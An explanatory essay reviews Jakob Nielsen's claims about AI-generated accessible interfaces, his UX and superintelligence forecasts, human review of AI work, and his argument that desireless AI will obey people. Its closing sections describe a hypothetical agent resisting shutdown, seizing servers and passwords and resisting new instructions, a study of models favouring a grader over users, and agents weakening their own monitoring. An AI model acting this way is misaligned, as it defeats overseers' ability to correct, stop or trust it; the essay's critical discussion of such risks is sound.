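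Nielsen gives two reasons. The first is that there are so many kinds of disability that most companies can't afford to test their products with people who have each of them, so they ignore the problem or do the minimum needed to pass a checklist. The second is that a spoken version of a visual design will, he argues, always be worse than the original, no matter how much money is spent on it. Blind people commonly use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud. A sighted traveler can glance over a table of forty flights and pick out the cheap ones, while a blind traveler has to listen to them in order or skip ahead and perhaps miss the best one.

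He makes an exception for people over 75 and people who read poorly, since simpler designs and plainer writing can help both groups. For everyone else his remedy is generative UI, an interface that AI produces for one user or one occasion. In what he calls the first generation, designers already used AI to draft screens that all users would see. In the second, which he expected in "maybe" five years, AI would build a new interface directly from the underlying data and functions each time someone opened the product. A blind traveler would then get a short spoken list with no visual page behind it. UX designers would write the AI's rules.

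Several critics rejected his standard of failure. Per Axbom, a Swedish accessibility specialist, pointed out that many people without disabilities also find computers difficult, so by the same test Nielsen's own field has failed. He also quoted Léonie Watson, a blind accessibility expert, who answered Nielsen by describing an ordinary day in which she bought groceries online, replied to emails, checked her calendar and had two meetings over the internet. Her day shows that accessibility work has achieved a great deal, but not how much longer these tasks take her than they would take a sighted person. Nielsen offered no data on that either, and his article cites no tests with disabled users.

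Axbom objected to Nielsen's argument about cost, saying that a company that can't solve every problem can still solve some, and that Nielsen was giving executives an excuse to stop trying. He added that Nielsen ignored how blind people use touchscreens. A phone's screen reader can speak whatever is under the user's finger, so the experience isn't purely linear.

The critics also objected to Nielsen's remedy. Adrian Roselli, in *Jakob Has Jumped the Shark*, found it paradoxical that the AI would have to learn how to design for disabled people from the field that Nielsen says has failed. The AI would also have to detect each user's disability. Axbom feared that this would require surveillance. Eric Eggert, in *“AI” won’t solve accessibility*, feared that disabled people would have to explain their needs in detail, taking over work that companies now pay professionals to do.

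Axbom and Eggert both argued that people depend on interfaces staying the same. Someone with a poor memory learns where a button is, and a relative or a help desk can give directions over the phone only if both people see the same screen. Eggert also worried that AI would simplify content for people with cognitive disabilities by leaving out information, and wanted the original to remain available to everyone. In *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*, Hidde de Vries quotes Watson's objection that generative AI "barely understands accessibility."

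Nielsen's critics still saw uses for AI. Eggert liked the idea of users telling a language model what text size and colors they want and having it change the browser settings. Watson, according to de Vries, has said that language models effectively made every image on the web accessible to blind people. Nielsen also had an ally in Gregg Vanderheiden, a former chair of the group that writes the web's main accessibility standard, who hopes that interfaces adapted to each user will one day make most accessibility regulation unnecessary.

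The objections about surveillance and sameness are strongest if each company generates the interfaces. If the AI runs on the user's own device, it can keep her preferences private and present every website in the same familiar way. But it still needs information about what is on each page and what each button does, and supplying that information is a large part of what the existing standards require.

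### Did the standards fail, or did companies ignore them?

The main standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which cover such things as text contrast, keyboard control and labels that a screen reader can read aloud. Eggert holds that these guidelines meet most needs and that companies just have to follow them, but most companies don't. WebAIM, an American accessibility organization, scans the home pages of a million websites every year, and from 2019 to 2025 it found violations on more than nine in ten.

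The evidence mostly supports the critics. Nielsen wrote that companies ignore accessibility or do the minimum, and a method can't be said to have failed if companies haven't used it. A reader commenting on Nielsen's newsletter said that such companies had "gestured and forgotten," and that using AI to solve the problem would take more work than following established practice.

But full compliance might not be enough. *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers* (Guriţă and Vatavu, 2025) cites research by Power and colleagues, who found that disabled users still ran into barriers on websites that followed the guidelines. Nielsen is right that passing a checklist doesn't make a product usable. For every other product, he recommends testing with users and fixing what goes wrong, but he gave up on that approach to accessibility because he was sure companies would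 never pay for it.

### Can AI build interfaces that disabled people can use?

Guriţă and Vatavu had two AI models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, write home pages for a banking app. Half the prompts asked only for a home page. The others also specified resizable text, strong contrast, clear structure and large buttons. Each model produced ten pages per prompt, and the researchers had two accessibility experts check the pages in addition to running automated tests.

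With the detailed prompts, the experts found fewer violations, and more pages showed keyboard users which item they had selected. But the automated tools found similar numbers of failures with both prompts, and problems remained with keyboard control and with the hidden structure that screen readers rely on. When asked to find faults in their own pages, the models were good at spotting weak contrast but worse at spotting more complex problems.

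These results support Watson's doubts about the AI of 2024, but both models are now far out of date. The study also didn't test what Nielsen proposed. The models wrote ordinary fixed pages, and the researchers judged the pages mainly against WCAG, while Nielsen wants to know whether disabled people can complete their tasks. A fair test would have blind users book the same flights on a website that follows the guidelines and through an interface that AI generates for them, then compare their success, speed and mistakes.

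### Agents in place of interfaces

Nielsen later went further and argued that AI agents would make interface design and accessibility work obsolete. If an agent books a flight on an airline's website, the traveler never has to use the site, so it no longer matters whether she would be able to use it.

Part of this appeals even to critics such as Axbom, who thinks that assistants that navigate existing websites under the user's supervision could greatly help disabled people without any new interfaces. Designers would still have plenty to do. Birman argues that people will keep doing for themselves the things they enjoy, and that someone has to decide which actions an agent can take in a product and what information it gets back, which requires understanding what the people it acts for want. Nielsen Norman Group's *Experience Design*, from October 2026, also extends the field to agents but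 keeps people's goals at its center.

Nielsen's position in *Intent by Discovery* is also more moderate: the graphical interface "will not disappear; it will be demoted." He expects people to state what they want and what the agent may do without asking, such as whether it may buy a ticket or only find one. The agent will then show its plan, ask for consent before any risky step, and afterwards list what it did and what the user can still undo. Buttons and sliders will remain for corrections and emergencies. Nielsen keeps his ten heuristics but reinterprets them. "Visibility of system status," for instance, now includes showing the system's interpretation of what the user wants.

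This version is more convincing, but it undercuts his claim about accessibility. A blind traveler with a good agent may not need an accessible airline website, but she would still need an accessible way to check the date and price before the agent pays.

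## Forecasts to 2030: design work, superintelligence and human control

AI agents may take over the design of interfaces as well as their use. In November 2026 Nielsen published a forecast of when, *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (Nielsen, 2026). His theory is that AI masters design tasks in order of how cheaply someone can check the results. Work that is expensive to check improves just as fast, but the improvement starts later. His timetable runs as follows:

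- 2026: AI drafts screens, which an expert then revises.
- 2027: AI produces variations within a design system, a company's stock of standard components and rules.
- 2028: AI runs whole user studies.
- 2029: AI predicts usability problems.
- 2030: AI does all design work with checkable results.

People will then have two jobs left: deciding what is worth doing and getting the team to agree on it.

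Nielsen had made parts of this forecast earlier. In *The Usability Scaling Law* (Nielsen, 2025), he predicted that AI trained on large amounts of usability data would make many user tests unnecessary. He seems to have postponed one prediction. In January 2026, he thought AI would carry out every step of a small usability study by that December, though it would not be good at spotting the problems. He now expects AI to run whole studies in 2028, perhaps because he now means studies done well.

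The theory fits how developers train AI. If a program can check an answer in a second, a model can practice on millions of attempts, as models do with code and mathematics. A usability test takes days and needs people. But most design work can be checked in several ways, and the faster ones measure less. A program can immediately confirm that a clinic's booking page has a date field and a button, but finding out whether patients book the right appointment requires testing with patients. AI may pass the first check years before the second, so the date at which it "masters" a task depends on which check is used.

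### Four out of five

The new theory replaces the one in *Estimating AI's Rate of Progress with UX Design and Research Methods* (Nielsen, 2025), from October 2025. There he predicted fast progress in interviews and survey analysis, fast-to-medium progress in watching users and spotting their problems, medium progress in turning those findings into designs, medium-to-slow progress in heuristic evaluation, and slow progress in simulating in detail how people use a product. He expected AI to progress fastest in methods that consist of language and slowest in those that need judgment or bodily experience. Thirteen months later he gave himself four out of five, "for the wrong reason," presumably because he now thinks the effort of checking explains the order better.

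Nielsen's main evidence on interviews is an experiment by Yuting Deng and colleagues, which compared 139 interviews led by GPT-5.1 with 24 led by professionals. He reports that the AI-led interviews were as deep, covered more themes and each cost about a fifth as much.

That looks very different from the research he had described in August. A Penn State team used a voice bot built on GPT-4o to interview 15 people, mostly undergraduates, about their AI habits. According to Nielsen, only 4.9% of the bot's 428 turns asked for an example or a specific detail, which is about 21 turns, or 1.4 per interview. Another 27% merely acknowledged what the person had said.

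Both results can be right. The Penn State team wanted to know what a team gets without extra effort, so it used an older model with an interview outline and a short prompt. Nielsen concluded in August that developers have to engineer depth into an AI interviewer. His verdict of "right" is therefore fair for good AI interviewers, but a team that sets up a plain chatbot shouldn't expect the same results. He also cites a small experiment by the research firm MeasuringU, in which participants did 34% of the talking with an AI moderator and 64% with a human one.

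The evidence on how well AI spots usability problems comes from a video of one test session, which Jim Lewis and Jeff Sauro of MeasuringU showed to two AI models. Each model found three of the four problems that a veteran researcher had found. One also raised six false alarms, so two-thirds of its list was wrong. Nielsen rightly warns against relying on the exact numbers, since one more miss would have cut a model's success rate from 75% to 50%.

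Nielsen judged that he had been wrong about design. He had expected AI to be better at finding problems than at solving them, but in a benchmark from Kombai, the top models met 99% of the criteria in 160 design briefs, and human designers met 98%. Kombai sells AI design tools, as Nielsen notes, and a design can meet its brief and still confuse users, so he may have judged himself too harshly.

A bigger problem with the grading is that the predictions were about how fast AI would improve, while a single study shows only how good it is on one date. In 2025 Nielsen had asked for a much stricter test, in which at least ten experts and twenty users would examine a prototype kept off the open internet. Researchers would then try each year's best models on it for at least three years, counting false alarms. For his verdicts on interviews, problem-spotting and design, he relied instead on separate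 studies with different models, tasks and measures.

The best evidence on speed concerns heuristic evaluation. The Baymard Institute, which publishes usability guidelines for online shops, has an AI tool that checks websites against them. Nielsen reported that the tool could apply 39 guidelines with 95% accuracy in May 2025, and 154 by January 2026. He counted his prediction of medium-to-slow progress among his successes, although a fourfold increase in eight months seems faster than that. Some of the increase may come from Baymard's own engineering rather than better models.

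His "slow" forecast for simulated users has more support. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (2026) found that AI-generated responses led to the same conclusion as a survey of 604 people but included far fewer distinct answers. Nielsen warned the same month that simulated users give feedback that is too nice. Teams that test to find problems they haven't thought of need the unusual answers and the complaints.

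Nielsen graded his own predictions and did not define "fast" or "medium" numerically, so another grader could easily have reached a different total. Four out of five is also the score he had said in advance he would consider good. Still, he published the predictions, reviewed them four years earlier than promised and marked one wrong, which few forecasters do.

### The date for superintelligence

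The timetable ends in 2030 because that is about when Nielsen expects superintelligence, AI that does every existing task better than any living person. In *18 Predictions for 2026* (Nielsen, 2026) he started from measurements by METR, an organization that estimates how long a task AI can complete on its own, in hours of human work. In late 2025 the figure was nearly five hours, and it was doubling every four months. Fifteen more doublings by the end of 2030 would multiply it by 32,768:

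5 hours × 2^15 ≈ 164,000 hours

That is about 80 working years. Nielsen estimates roughly 100 and expects AI to do all that work in less than a day.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which had been seven months before it shortened to four. At the older rate, five hours would grow to only about 1,900 by the end of 2030, or one working year. Results from early 2026 favored Nielsen's forecast, since one model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 16 hours in March. But only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so the measurements were becoming less reliable as the times grew longer.

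Being able to do long tasks also doesn't mean beating the best human at every task. In work described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, researchers used more than 17,000 evaluations by workers to forecast AI's progress. If trends continue, they expect AI to succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, at a minimally sufficient quality. That would be very fast progress, but it falls well short of superintelligence by 2030.

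Nielsen does not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) until around 2035. His demanding definition requires a system to learn new skills efficiently for problems unlike anything in its training. He also writes that AGI will follow "shortly" after superintelligence, which he says will be better than people at inventing AI and could improve by a factor of 4,000 a year. At that rate, a five-year gap between superintelligence and AGI is hard to explain.

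### Eighteen predictions at mid-year

In July 2026 Nielsen graded all eighteen of that year's predictions in *2026 AI and UX Predictions* (Nielsen, 2026). He gave each a percentage for how much of it had come true, with 50% meaning on schedule, and the average was 63%. His prediction that the shortage of computing power would continue scored highest, at 88%, and the one on AI agents got 78%. Generative UI scored 47%, partly because expert users rely on controls staying in the same place. The lowest score, 38%, went to his prediction that big AI labs would buy the companies that make only images, video or music.

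He gives no method for these scores and applies no consistent rule, so they are better read as his impression of the pace than as a measure of accuracy. He had predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026, and reasoned that such a prediction can score at most 50% halfway through the year. Yet he gave 57% to his prediction that human-made content would not become a broad luxury category. He gave 55% to the prediction that "maybe" there would be a new way of scaling AI, which no outcome could have contradicted. He gave 43% to a comeback of apprenticeships, although companies had mostly just stopped hiring juniors.

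His account of what he missed is more useful. He had not foreseen that the US government would restrict foreigners' access to the most advanced American models, or that countries would turn to Chinese open models in response. He also missed Google turning its search engine into an agent for the mass market, and Apple's return to AI through its operating systems. He noted that in each case a government or company had taken control of who could use AI or how they reached it. He had predicted what the technology would do but paid too little attention to who would control access to it.

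### Which human roles will last

Nielsen used to think people would keep three roles: agency, judgment and persuasion. Agency meant deciding what should be done, such as which video to make, and judgment meant choosing the best of the options AI produces for how to do it. By February 2026 he thought AI's judgment was improving with computing power and would probably overtake people's. In June he dropped judgment from the list because he thought AI would soon know more than people about what works and what makes money.

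Nielsen accepts that AI already writes more persuasively than people and expects it to write all advertising copy. He still leaves one kind of persuasion to humans, which is meeting colleagues and getting them to embrace an idea, because he believes this requires a person in the room. That may be true of a tense board meeting, but a lot of business persuasion already happens in documents and video calls.

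Agency is harder to separate from judgment than Nielsen suggests. Choosing which video to make is partly a judgment about what viewers want, and an AI that knows better how to make it will probably know that better too. People would still have the right to decide, which doesn't depend on skill, but they will keep that agency only if they insist on it. A company's owner can go on choosing projects even when AI would choose better, but she'll be tempted to stop if her competitors let AI choose theirs and earn more.

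### When reviewers make results worse

In *When Humans Add Negative Value* (Nielsen, 2025), Nielsen questioned the usual advice to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks or corrects what AI does. He argued that this often makes the results worse, citing an MIT review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but no better than the best AI alone.

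In one of the experiments, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with AI's help. They did worse than AI alone because they didn't know when to trust it. With photographs of birds, experts got 81% right, AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. People who check AI's work tend to improve the results when they are better than AI at the task and to lower their quality when they are worse at it. As AI improves, more of them will lower the quality. Creative work has been an exception so far. MIT Sloan's account of the review reports gains there and mostly losses in decision-making.

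Results also depend on how people and AI work together. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which diagnoses were better when ChatGPT went first and doctors gave a second opinion than when either worked alone. When the doctors went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's own. In a study of radiologists described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, seeing the AI's assessment made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. A team's poor result may therefore be due to the procedure rather than the person.

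Average accuracy is also not the only reason to have a reviewer. If an agent has access to a hospital's records, somebody should be able to stop it from deleting them, and a reviewer could be worth having for that even if they slightly lower the agent's average performance. Nielsen partly allows for this, since he sees value in a human safeguard until AI is reliable. He also wants designers to build in rules for when AI must hand control to a person, so that safety doesn't depend on someone's judgment in the moment.

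### The argument that people will control superintelligence

In his newsletter of June 29, 2026, Nielsen asks how people could stay in charge of something far smarter than they are. He begins with lion tamers, who control a much stronger animal by being more intelligent. People won't have that advantage over superintelligence, but he thinks they have another one, which is that they are animals. His argument has four steps:

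1. The drives to dominate, survive and reproduce come from evolution.
2. People designed AI; it did not evolve.
3. AI therefore has no such drives, or any other desires.
4. Since it wants nothing for itself, it will do what people tell it to do.

Part of this is sound. Chess programs have been better than any human for many years, and none has tried to stop its owner from switching it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, agrees that an intelligent system need not have human ambitions. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

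But Bostrom also argued that AI doesn't need a survival drive to protect itself. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running all year. If someone switches the agent off in March, the site is more likely to fail, so the agent has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire extra servers and passwords, which would help it keep the site up, and to resist new instructions that might make it neglect the site. These things are useful for almost any goal, so an agent would tend to seek them even if it didn't value them for their own sake. Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence.

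If he is right, an AI without evolved drives could still seek power because someone gave it a job to do. The website agent could seek power only if it planned far ahead, took into account that people can switch it off, and gave too little weight to any instruction to let them. A chess program considers only moves on the board, but Nielsen expects people to manage AI agents that carry out year-long projects, which would require much broader planning.

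People also only partly design AI. Engineers design the training, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including behavior nobody intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader favored. Wanting to please a grader is very different from wanting to dominate, and safety training might have weakened the tendency. But it grew without evolution, and it can lead a model to do something other than what its users want.

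Evidence from AI already in use also counts against the last step. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Even if all four steps were correct, the argument would leave out misuse by people. An AI that does what it is told will also obey a dictator or a criminal, and on Nielsen's account the drive to dominate belongs to the people who give the orders. In his mid-year review, published three days later, he concluded that he had underestimated governments and companies taking control of AI, but he didn't apply that lesson to superintelligence.

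Nielsen was more cautious earlier, writing in November 2025 that making sure AI's values align with ours "will be critical when humans step back completely." There would be much less to align if AI had no desires and simply followed orders.

### Less review and human control

Nielsen takes the difficulty of control more seriously in his practical advice than in his argument about evolution. In his mid-year review, he points out that an agent that works for 16 hours produces 16 hours of output that somebody has to trust or inspect, and that the experienced people who could inspect it are scarce. He recommends showing reviewers the riskiest changes first, marking where the AI is unsure, and checking samples instead of everything. In September 2026 he added that AI should show the context, sources and rules behind its answers. He also called undo the user's "escape hatch" that month, though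 undo can't reverse harms such as the leak of a medical record.

People can review less of AI's work and still control it. A hospital director sets rules, looks at a sample of cases and can suspend a doctor, all without checking every diagnosis. But this works only if she finds out when something goes wrong and has the power to stop it. If AI does 100 years of work in a day, as Nielsen forecasts for 2030, even a 1% sample would contain a year's work. People would need other AI systems to check most of the work, and would have to know whether they could trust those systems.

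Nielsen expects some companies to keep a person in charge only on paper, as a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures he or she could not realistically have prevented.

His clearest statement on AI policy is in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* (Nielsen, 2023), where he wrote that the only ethical approach to AI was "full speed ahead." He would use AI wherever it produces better results than the average person available to do the job. His main example is self-driving cars, which had 93% fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers in insurance data. He estimated that using them everywhere could save 1.25 million lives a year, which assumes that deaths would fall as much as injury claims.

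In 2026 he criticized the American restrictions on foreign access to AI models, arguing that they created demand for Chinese ones. But he wants AI products to disclose which model produced an answer and how much reasoning it used, and suspects regulators will eventually require this. Neither article discusses whether developers should pause before building superintelligence, and his enthusiasm for self-driving cars doesn't show what he thinks about that.

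His standard for using AI, that the average outcome counts and not the outliers, has a weakness that matters more as AI becomes more powerful. The standard is reasonable for cars, because even a terrible crash kills few people compared with the number that safer driving would save. But if people lost control of a superintelligence, the harm could outweigh all the earlier gains.
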